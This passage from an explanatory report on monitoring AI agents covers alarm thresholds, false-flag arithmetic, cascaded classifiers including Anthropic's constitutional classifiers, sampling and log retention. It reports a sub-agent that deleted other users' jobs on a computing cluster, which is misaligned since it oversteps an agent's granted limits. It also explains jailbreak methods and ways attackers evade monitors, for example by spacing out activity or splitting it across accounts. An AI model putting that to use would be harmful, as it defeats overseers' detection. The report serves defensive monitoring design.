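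*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the least encouraging results. The researchers developed alarm rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM alarm detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but also went off in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted. The tests were small, and conversations differ from a bank's daily counts. Still, the results suggest that the bank shouldn't trust its old thresholds after a model update, when it most needs the alarm. It would do better to have people read a random sample for the first weeks.

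The bank's alarm also depends on officers correcting the errors they see. If they grow tired and approve more notes without reading them, errors can rise while corrections fall. A small random sample that someone reads carefully would provide better data for the running sum than the officers' corrections.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 10 of the bank's million runs a year are harmful, and that a screen catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The screen would flag 9 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged runs would be harmful.

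In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful runs that the screen detects and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With a base rate of one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Better detection hardly helps, since catching every harmful run would add only one true flag. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%. If harm were more common, at 1,000 runs in a million, the share of the same screen's flags that are right would rise to about 8%. A supplier's claim about the accuracy of its flags therefore means little to the bank unless harm is about as common at the bank as in the supplier's tests.

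The false-positive rate may also be higher or lower than the assumed 1%. When Kahani and colleagues introduced errors into the part of their software that recognises types of data, up to 16% of harmless cases set off the rules. The bank would get 160,000 false flags a year at that rate, but 500 at a rate of 0.05%.

The false-flag rate also depends on the unit being screened, which is a bigger problem with agents than with chatbots. If the software checks each of a run's 40 steps separately, with an independent 1% chance of a false flag at each, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless run is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The bank needs to know whether a quoted rate refers to a step, a message or a whole run.

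People have to review all these flags. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 flags take 2,500 hours a year, or about 280 hours for every harmful run found. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that analysts routinely miss important signals. They add that someone reviewing an onboarding case must be able to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. Fifteen minutes may be too short for that. Reviewers will probably also get into the habit of dismissing flags after they have dismissed a thousand in a row.

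### Adding a second examination

A better classifier can check the flagged runs before any person does. Suppose it flags 95% of the harmful runs it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the screen's.

| | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | about 2,500 hours |
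| Screen, then second classifier | about 8.6 | about 100 | about 8% | about 27 hours |

The bank now catches 85.5% of the harm instead of 90%, because the second classifier misses some of what the screen found, but there is about 99% less to read. Reviewers still see about twelve false flags for each true one, but they have time to spend an hour on each flag.

The result depends heavily on the two classifiers making independent errors. Both might wrongly flag the same harmless oddity, such as a passport in an unusual script. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 10% of the screen's false flags instead of 1%, the reviewers would get 1,000 false flags and fewer than 1% of all flags would be right. Two models trained on the same examples are likely to make the same mistakes, so the bank should measure the combined error rate rather than multiply the suppliers' figures.

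The arrangement also saves computing costs. If the screen costs *c*₁ per run, the second classifier costs *c*₂, and the screen passes on a share *e* of all runs, then

cost per run = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on recognising objects in images, where a first layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates. The formula shows that once *e* is small, reducing it further saves little, because most of the remaining cost comes from the screen, which every run has to pass through.

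### How Anthropic cut the cost of screening

Anthropic has the best-documented use of this design in a commercial AI system. Its constitutional classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden information, in this case mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that a model uses to generate their training examples.

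Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested prototype classifiers that were too strict to sell because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They then trained a cheaper and more selective version to block chemical-weapons content. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of attacks generated with techniques left out of the classifiers' training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

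In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in three steps. First, they made the classifier judge each answer together with the request that produced it, which made the system harder to fool but raised its cost by 50%. Second, they put a lighter classifier in front, which cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the two together cost 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the cost of running the main classifier on everything. The lighter classifier accounts for 77% of that sum, which is the share the paper reports.

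The obvious way to save more compute was therefore to use a lighter screen. The final system uses a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. According to the paper, a probe on one open model needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With the screen using almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the formula gives 5.5% of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. That is an eightfold reduction from the previous version, again in line with the paper.

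| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged with its request | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Lighter classifier in front | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front (final system) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of the final system at roughly 1% if it is applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is about 0.8%. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

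The reduction in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from an earlier system and a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. They also found that the final system refuses somewhat more than the version with a lighter classifier in front.

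The evidence of better detection is also limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the final system and no universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question. With only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher, which would put it above the previous generation's measured rate. Expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the lighter classifier, though this took much effort and automated tools. None of these rates measures the share of real misuse that the classifiers miss, because nobody knows how much misuse the traffic contained.

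The design combines continuous monitoring with targeted checks. The probe examines every exchange while the model is writing, and the stronger classifier examines only those that look suspicious. The classifier does not examine about 94.5% of exchanges, though software still examines what every user writes.

The two stages in the final system are also not independent in the sense used above, because the system averages their scores for exchanges that the probe passes on to the second stage, with slightly more weight on the probe's score. This works well because the two stages make different errors. Their scores on attack attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did.

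The bank can copy only part of the design. A probe needs access to the inside of the model, which the provider usually has and the bank doesn't. The bank could instead screen every run with a separate light classifier. If this cost a third as much as a full examination and sent 10% of runs on for one, the bank's assumed yearly bill of $50,000 for examining each finished run once would fall to about $22,000. Defining the harm is a harder problem. Anthropic's staff could list in advance which weapons information to block, but such a list is much harder to write for unfair risk notes, because the same sentence may be fair to one applicant and unfair to another.

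### What a random sample can find

A random sample picks runs by chance, whatever score the software gave them. If the bank reads a share *q* of all runs, each harmful run has a probability of 1 − *q* of escaping. With *k* harmful runs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Suppose the bank reads 1% of its million runs. If 10 are harmful, it has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one of them. If 300 are harmful, the chance is 95%. To have a 95% chance when only 10 are harmful, it would have to read about 26% of all runs. That would take about 65,000 hours and cost $3.9 million at the rates assumed earlier. The formula holds only if readers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only half, the bank must use half the value of *q*.

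If the bank finds no harmful runs in a random sample, it can only put an upper limit on the share that are harmful. When a share *p* of runs is harmful, the chance that *n* random runs are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule explains the limit applied earlier to OpenAI's monitor. Ten thousand clean runs put the limit at 0.03%, so the bank still couldn't tell whether it had 300 harmful runs in a million or none.

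Sampling is much better at measuring common failures. If the surname error affects 2% of runs, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 examples and will usually put the rate between 1% and 3%. Reading that sample takes 250 hours. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of runs read, so a small bank needs nearly as large a sample as a big one. Reviewers can find the surname error without knowing about it beforehand, as long as they can recognise a bad risk note. Sampling will usually miss a rare leak, however serious, and it may miss harm that someone spreads over many innocent-looking sessions.

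The sample must include runs that no software flagged. Reading flagged runs shows how many flags are right, but not how many harmful runs the screen missed. The bank would expect nine true flags from a screen that detects 90% of 10 harmful runs, but also from one that detects 0.9% of 1,000. Only the unflagged runs can help distinguish these cases. If reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and find no harmful ones, they can set a loose limit of about 1,000 missed harmful runs per million.

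The bank can use its reading time better by sampling unevenly. It might read one in ten of the runs that scored just below the threshold for a flag, and one in a thousand of the rest. To estimate the total, it counts each harmful run from the first group as ten and each one from the second as a thousand. If the scores predict harm reasonably well, this finds more of it for the same effort. The bank still needs the sample from the second group, because a kind of failure that the screen doesn't detect may well get a low score. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. A sample drawn only from high scores would be an example.

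Reading only a sample of the records is different from recording only a sample. Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security, where companies coped with growing traffic by logging, for example, one packet of data in every thousand. This works for estimating traffic, but if the bank recorded only one application in a thousand, it would almost certainly have no record of the application when a particular rejected applicant complained.

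Random reading exposes some applicants' files to a reviewer without any sign that something is wrong. But it doesn't single anyone out because of their nationality or surname, and reviewers can work from a redacted copy.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Anthropic's experience supports the main objection to targeted checks, that a trigger finds only what its designer foresaw. The company's first classifiers examined requests and answers separately, and later testing revealed two classes of attack that got past them for that reason. Until then, those attacks would have raised no flag and so received no closer examination. An organisation that relied on flags alone could have taken their absence as a sign of safety.

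Anthropic discovered the gap by hiring people to attack the system, which is a good way to find failures that an adversary could cause on purpose. Random samples are better for finding ordinary mistakes that nobody predicted, as long as the mistakes are common enough to turn up. Alarms based on what healthy runs look like can also help, because they flag anything unusual. But they can flag harmless changes, such as the many unusual applications a bank receives when it opens its first branch in another country, and they would miss an agent that has always treated double surnames badly, because its behavior would look normal.

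Srikumar and Nguyen propose to use more of all these methods where more is at stake. They complain that engineering budgets currently decide what companies monitor, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. Companies could start ranking their agents by risk now, without waiting for the industry to agree on common formats. For the bank, such tiers might look like this:

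| Agent | Automated screening | Random reading | Checks on a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises internal meetings, with no other access | Light screen only | 100 runs a quarter | After complaints and model updates |
| Drafts letters that a clerk sends | Light screen, then second classifier | 300 runs a quarter | Also when clerks rewrite more letters than usual |
| Onboards clients and queries credit files | The same, plus rules that can block a tool call | 1,000 runs a quarter, with extra near misses | All six triggers, with a check after every update |

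The numbers are illustrative. By the rule of three, the smallest sample could rule out a failure rate above about 3% each quarter, which is probably enough for meeting notes that the participants will read anyway. The largest could rule out a rate above 0.3%.

Tiers only partly address the objection. They put the broadest search where an unforeseen failure would do the most damage, but the bank has to predict where that is. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw shows how that prediction can go wrong, because an assistant that handles email sounds harmless. The bank should rank agents by the data they can reach and the actions they can take, not by their intended job, so that a meeting assistant with access to the whole mailbox ranks near the top.

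Even then, a single leak by a route nobody had thought of would probably escape both the triggers and the sample. The bank might hear of it from the applicant months later, and it could then investigate only if the trace still existed.

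## How long records must be kept to detect misuse

The bank needs to keep traces to answer complaints and to find misuse that no single trace reveals. A complaint usually concerns a single run, so the retention period for complaints depends on how late people make them. To find misuse that no single trace reveals, the bank needs to examine enough traces together to tell a pattern from chance.

### Harm that no single exchange shows

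Suppose a thief has a bank clerk's password and uses the onboarding agent to run two extra credit checks each working day on people who never applied for an account. Each check looks like ordinary work, and an alarm set for 300 queries an hour won't go off. After a month, the thief has run about 40 checks without a matching application. Software that compares the month's checks with the list of applicants can find them easily, but only if the month's records still exist.

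AI providers face the same problem with API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems, data or staff. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is. This is the most direct evidence that comparing requests finds attacks that single checks miss. But it doesn't show how many attacks the single checks caught, or how many days passed between the requests that revealed the attackers.

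Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) names three more kinds of misuse: best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. If each has a 1% chance of working, 300 variations have a 95% chance of at least one success. In data extortion, criminals steal data and demand money to keep it private. An attacker can spread the stages of espionage or extortion over many sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that kept records between sessions so that each could continue the last one's work. A provider that deletes every exchange immediately would have less of a record of such an attack than the attacker.

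OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes the problem in similar terms in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Her example is someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Many honest security staff ask both questions, so even the combination is only a reason to look further.

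Detecting these kinds of misuse requires records covering very different lengths of time. A day's records would reveal an attacker who sends 300 variations of a request in an afternoon. Detecting the thief at the bank would take some weeks of records, and detecting a patient spy might take months.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts to and outputs from its most capable models. The rule applies to "covered models", which Anthropic designates when their abilities create a higher risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) lists six as of November: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable, which is generally available, and the same versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

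Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Those organisations included:

- users of Anthropic's own developer platform who had set up ZDR there
- companies that used the coding agent Claude Code with ZDR under an enterprise plan
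- customers who reached Claude with ZDR through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements could keep ZDR for older models, but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use a covered model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that the requirement overrode ZDR agreements customers had already negotiated, with no opt-out.

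Anthropic says it keeps the data because its classifiers can detect some attacks only by examining many requests together. It promised not to train models on the data. It automatically deletes the data after 30 days, except for content that its safety systems have flagged and data that the law requires it to keep. The list of covered models describes the first exception as data under a safety investigation and gives the period as "at least" 30 days. Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

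The legal exception can be broad. According to the same article, the court in the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never stored their data. A court can override a company's promise to delete records after 30 days, but only for records that still exist.

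In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It added that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Lutkus (2026) argued in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that restricted access and logged reviews are not the same as storing nothing, which matters to anyone bound by legal privilege or medical confidentiality. Help Net Security reports that regulated firms also had to notify their own customers and rework contracts to add Anthropic as a company that holds their data.

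Other organisations wanted to protect trade secrets. According to Global Security Mag, Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention, and Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to test Fable 5 because testing would have exposed the foundation's private questions. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum, objected that Anthropic promised deletion only "in almost all cases", and pointed out that with a coding agent, "all traffic" amounts to nearly all the code a company is working on.

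Some security specialists sided with Anthropic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that companies already keep logs of databases and email, and that anyone with data too sensitive for such logging can run an open model on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs said that providers can't find new forms of abuse without logs. Anthropic also published endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

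Anthropic has since changed where the data can be stored but not how long it must be kept. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that the company was backing away from the requirement. Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable as a temporary measure. But according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which began to replace that measure in November, still requires 30 days of records, though customers may now hold them in their own cloud accounts.

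### The evidence for 30 days

Anthropic's public explanations support keeping data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detection requires storage "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security noticed that Anthropic never claims 30 days is mathematically necessary. Anthropic also published a technical white paper on the rule, which Lutkus cites as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. The title suggests that the paper covers how Anthropic protects and reviews stored data rather than how long it needs to keep the data.

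Anthropic also has not disclosed how much past activity its systems examine together. If they examine only the last seven days, the other 23 days of records may help an investigator but are not used for automatic detection.

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report give a rough idea of how long real misuse lasts:

| Activity | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| From one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems | 3 hours |
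| Breach of a software company, from first access to bulk theft | A few hours |
| Attempts against about 30 AI companies | 4 days |
| Attacks on other organisations with one stolen AI key | 3 weeks |
| Political hacking campaign run entirely on stolen AI keys | 1 month |

Thirty days of records would cover nearly all of the longest campaigns here, while a week would cover only a quarter to a third of them. Retention does little to help prevent the breaches that took hours.

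The table is weak evidence for how long records should be kept, though. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could report only campaigns it had found. The length of those campaigns also partly reflects when Anthropic intervened. A campaign too slow to detect in 30 days of records might never appear in such a report. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, so the rule is a precaution against what these models might make possible rather than a response to misuse of them that Anthropic had already seen.

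### An illustration of what a longer window adds

A simple model shows how retention affects detection. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose software looks for weak signals, such as a credit check with no application behind it. Each has an innocent explanation most of the time. A harmless account produces *m* weak signals a day on average, and misuse adds another *s*. Over a window of *W* days, the harmless account produces about *mW* signals. If they occur independently, this number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(*mW*). Misuse adds *sW* signals. The separation between the two accounts, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

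*sW* / √(*mW*) = *s* × √(*W*/*m*)

Let *m* be 0.2, or one weak signal every five days, and *s* be 0.3. The table below also shows how many misused accounts the software would catch if the bank set the threshold high enough to flag at most one harmless account in 1,000 per window.

| Window | Average signals, harmless account | Average signals, misused account | Separation | Misused accounts caught |
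|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 30 days | 6 | 15 | 3.7 | 43% |
| 90 days | 18 | 45 | 6.4 | 97% |

One day of records is almost useless for detecting misuse. Even 30 days of records catches fewer than half of the misused accounts, because the bank has to wait for 16 signals before it can flag an account without also flagging too many legitimate ones.

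The last column exaggerates the advantage of long windows, because it counts only one examination for each window length. If the misuse lasts 90 days, the bank can examine 13 separate weeks and would catch about 58% of misused accounts in at least one of them. With three separate 30-day windows, it would catch about 82%. More examinations also produce more false flags. Over the 90 days, weekly windows would wrongly flag about 0.8% of harmless accounts, compared with 0.1% for a single 90-day window.

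Stored data grow in proportion to *W*, while separation grows only with the square root of *W*. Extending retention from 30 to 90 days triples the data but multiplies the separation by 1.7. The disk space costs the bank very little, as the earlier estimate of $1,600 a year showed. The greater concern is that a thief could copy the whole archive in one breach. With a million applications a year, a 30-day archive holds about 82,000 applicants' files at any time, and a 90-day archive holds about 247,000.

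### Where the model breaks down

*Normal behaviour differs between accounts.* A clerk in the fraud department may run many checks without an application, and a security firm asks about attacks every day. Suppose the normal rate varies from one account to another with a standard deviation of 0.1 signals a day. Unlike chance variation, this difference doesn't average out over time. The separation becomes

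*sW* / √(*mW* + (0.1*W*)²)

This figure is 2.3 at 30 days and 2.7 at 90, and it can never exceed 3, so keeping records three times as long helps very little in this version of the model. The bank would do better to compare each clerk with others who do the same job, or with the clerk's own past behavior.

*Attackers can use several accounts.* If an attacker divides the activity evenly among three accounts and the software examines each separately, the separation falls to a third. The bank would then need a window nine times as long to compensate, or 270 days instead of 30. If the software links the three accounts, a window three times as long, or 90 days, is enough. Linking accounts can therefore help more than keeping records longer, but it requires data such as device and network details, which are also intrusive.

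*Misuse may be shorter than the window.* Three weeks of misuse has a separation of 3.1 if the software counts signals over exactly those weeks, but only 1.5 over 90 days, because the other 69 days add harmless signals. Software can search shorter periods within a long archive, so the extra records don't have to reduce detection, but they don't improve it.

An attacker who knows the window can work around it by spacing out the activity. This gives providers a reason to keep the exact length secret, as Anthropic does, but it also keeps customers from judging whether 30 days of storage is necessary.

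If the software examines only a share *q* of requests, the separation shrinks to √*q* times its full value. Anthropic's monitors examine 0.2% of one category of the company's internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is. At that rate, a separation of 3.7 would shrink to less than 0.2, and the software would have little chance of connecting two related requests.

### Short-lived content and longer-lived summaries

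The model uses only the number of weak signals, not the passport scans, the risk notes or the agent's reasoning. The bank could examine each run, record any weak signal, such as a credit check the clerk's account made without an application, and delete the rest of the trace after a week. Keeping these counts for 90 days would give the bank the whole benefit shown in the table with only a small fraction of the data. The running sum described earlier for error rates also carries only a single number from one day to the next.

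To study misuse over a long period, Anthropic summarized the activity of each of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that how attackers coordinated their operations had replaced technical skill as what distinguished the high-risk ones, and it updated its detection systems accordingly. But Anthropic had already identified these accounts, so the study doesn't show that summaries would have been enough to find them.

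The main weakness of a count is that someone must decide in advance what to count. If the bank learns in May that forged documents have been arriving with a particular hidden instruction, it can't search April's counts for that instruction. A reviewer also can't use an old count to find out what happened. Twelve checks without an application may mean theft, or a clerk who enters applications a day late. The reviewer could find out which from the traces in minutes, but without them the bank might have to question an honest employee about events from two months ago.

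A summary can also identify people without naming them. Any neighbour could recognise a woman described as "half-owner of the only bakery in her village, husband behind on two loans". In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave outside researchers summaries of groups of consumer conversations. Before sharing any results, its staff checked every group summary by hand, partly to see whether it would compromise users' privacy.

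Donald McFarlane of Xcape told Global Security Mag that thousands of mundane interactions can together reveal extremely sensitive information about a person or company. His point applies especially to summaries, because software produces them to show what many interactions have in common. A 90-day summary of a clerk's behaviour may be more intrusive than any single trace, so the bank should restrict access to it and delete it on a fixed date too.

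### Rolling buffers

Another way to limit storage is a rolling buffer, which holds the most recent activity and overwrites the oldest. When a trigger occurs, someone freezes the buffer to keep the relevant part for investigation, and the rest is overwritten on schedule.

Aircraft have used this method for decades. A cockpit voice recorder keeps only the most recent sound from the flight deck, and for many years the standard length was two hours. In a crash, the recorder lost power and stopped, which preserved the recording. After a safe landing, however, somebody had to realise that the recording mattered and switch the recorder off before it was overwritten.

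In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco almost landed on a taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again before the airline understood how serious the event was, and the next flight overwrote the cockpit voice recording. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder within two hours, so investigators lost that recording too.

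After the San Francisco incident, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended recorders that hold 25 hours. Europe had already decided to require that length for newly built large aircraft, and a 2024 US law requires it for airliners, with several years to refit older ones. These recorders hold more than twelve times as much as before, but they still record over old audio, so the conversation on an uneventful flight is lost after about another day of flying.

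The aviation case shows that the right length depends on how long it takes someone to notice a problem and act. The duration of the event itself matters much less. The bank can estimate this delay from past complaints. Suppose they arrive 20 days after the run on average, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. The share of complaints for which the trace still exists is then 1 − *e*^(−*L*/20), where *L* is the length of the buffer in days:

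| Buffer | Complaints with a surviving trace |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% |
| 30 days | 78% |
| 90 days | 99% |

Real delays can be much longer than this curve implies. OpenAI traced the earliest activity related to its July 2026 incident to 12 May, so a 30-day buffer frozen in mid-July would have lost the first month of records. The bank may also be legally required to keep certain logs for a minimum period, such as the six months that some laws set.

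Keeping records longer doesn't help if the activity was never recorded. The risk report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated offline monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster, and one of the sub-agents it started deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, according to ai.rud.is, but can't confirm this without a record.

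When the bank freezes records, the freeze needs the same limits as a targeted check. A complaint about one risk note justifies saving that run, and perhaps others with the same fault, for as long as the investigation lasts. If the bank froze the whole buffer after every complaint, it would soon be keeping everything.

### Keeping only what software flags

Deleting ordinary activity at once and keeping only flagged items requires the least storage. Amazon's cloud service takes this approach with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, according to Amazon documentation quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. The service keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection.

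This suits misuse that a single exchange reveals. When misuse is spread over many sessions, whether this approach works depends on how sensitive the classifier is, because each request may look harmless on its own. One solution is to set a low threshold for keeping a request and a high one for showing it to a person. If an account makes 50 requests a day, the weak signals in the model correspond to 0.4% of requests from a harmless account and 1% from a misused one. If the bank kept the content of those requests for 90 days, it would have everything the model counts and the text a reviewer needs to check a suspicion.

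The arrangement fails if the flagging fails, as a fault at Anthropic showed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for blocking dangerous biological content did not run on the traffic of its human-feedback contractors. The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped the system from logging flags. The fault affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contractors, took part, according to ai.rud.is.

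Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts. It ran a newer model over them, which flagged 62 that were not from authorised testers, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. It would have had nothing to examine if it had kept only flagged items, and could have checked only about the last of the eleven months if it had deleted everything after 30 days.

The bank can protect itself against such a failure without keeping every trace for a year. It can divide its records by how sensitive they are and how long each is likely to be useful, and delete them in stages:

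| Material | Illustrative retention period |
|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning and copies of scans in an unflagged trace | 30 days |
| Tool calls and the risk note | Until the deadline for complaints, or the legal minimum if longer |
| Weak signals, with the text that produced them | 90 days |
| Flagged runs | Until the check closes, with a fixed outer limit |
| Random 1% of full traces, redacted where possible | 1 year |

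The random sample is meant for failures like Anthropic's. One percent of 133 million exchanges is about 1.3 million. If the company had kept only those and found no misuse, it could have used the rule of three to estimate that fewer than about one exchange in 440,000 involved misuse, provided the reviewing model reliably detected it. The full set could still have contained up to about 300 undetected harmful exchanges. That is too many if a single one might help someone make a weapon, but probably acceptable if the harm is a misspelled surname.

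## Who stores the records and who may read them

Until the bank's records are deleted, the risk to an applicant depends on whose servers hold them and who can open her file. Large banks have pressed this point. According to Help Net Security, eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi, spent months with Anthropic defining who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what software could see, and when a person could look at the data.

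### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What remains after the answer | Where | Who may read it | What leaves the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | No prompts or outputs | Nowhere | Nobody, though software screens each exchange in passing | Nothing |
| Stored only when flagged | Flagged exchanges | With the AI provider or cloud service | Its reviewers | Reports that the law requires |
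| Everything stored by the provider | All exchanges, for a set period | With the AI provider or cloud service | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | Copies opened for review |
| Everything stored by the customer | All exchanges, for a set period | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff, and the provider's software | Alerts |
| Only a narrow signal released | Whatever the customer keeps | With the customer, or with the provider under the customer's keys | The customer's staff, and the provider's software | A category and a severity level |

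Customer storage and a narrow signal can go together, and the new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic combine them.

Promises to store nothing usually have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, even under zero data retention the company may keep a session's content for up to two years if its safety systems flag the session.

Several features useful for agents also fall outside ZDR. Anthropic keeps data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. It keeps transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, its agent-hosting service, until the customer deletes them. Anthropic doesn't block ZDR customers from using either, so a developer at the bank could move the onboarding agent to the hosted service and start storing applicants' files there without seeing a warning.

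The terms also depend on where the bank buys the model. Anthropic processes the data if a customer uses Claude directly or through Microsoft Foundry, whereas Amazon and Google process it on their own platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' models, customers choose a retention mode. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers who need guaranteed zero retention to select "none". Turning off the separate "store" setting isn't enough, because AWS may still keep data from some models for safety review, in a form that the customer can't retrieve. Another mode lets AWS staff review content without sharing it with the model's developer, and another lets AWS share it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a general policy of "zero operator access", under which Amazon's staff can't see customers' data, with exceptions for particular models.

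The terms on who stores and reads records can change quickly, as they did for Claude Fable, one of the models covered by Anthropic's 30-day rule. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that Fable 5 worked on Bedrock only in the mode that sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. Data from all earlier models on Bedrock had stayed with Amazon, and many companies' legal and security reviewers had approved the service because of that guarantee. Fable 5.1, released about three months later, required the mode in which AWS keeps and reviews the data. The customer's records were equally complete under both terms, but a different company's staff could read them.

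Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it stores itself. Only a small group of approved reviewers may read them, and only through a controlled route, for example after a conversation is flagged. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

An access log deters snooping and helps the bank discover it afterward, provided the bank can see the log. The bank can make the stored traces unreadable by withdrawing the encryption key, but encryption doesn't hide them from software that has permission to use the key, and a scan for misuse needs that permission.

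### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed a way to compare a customer's interactions over time without its staff seeing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

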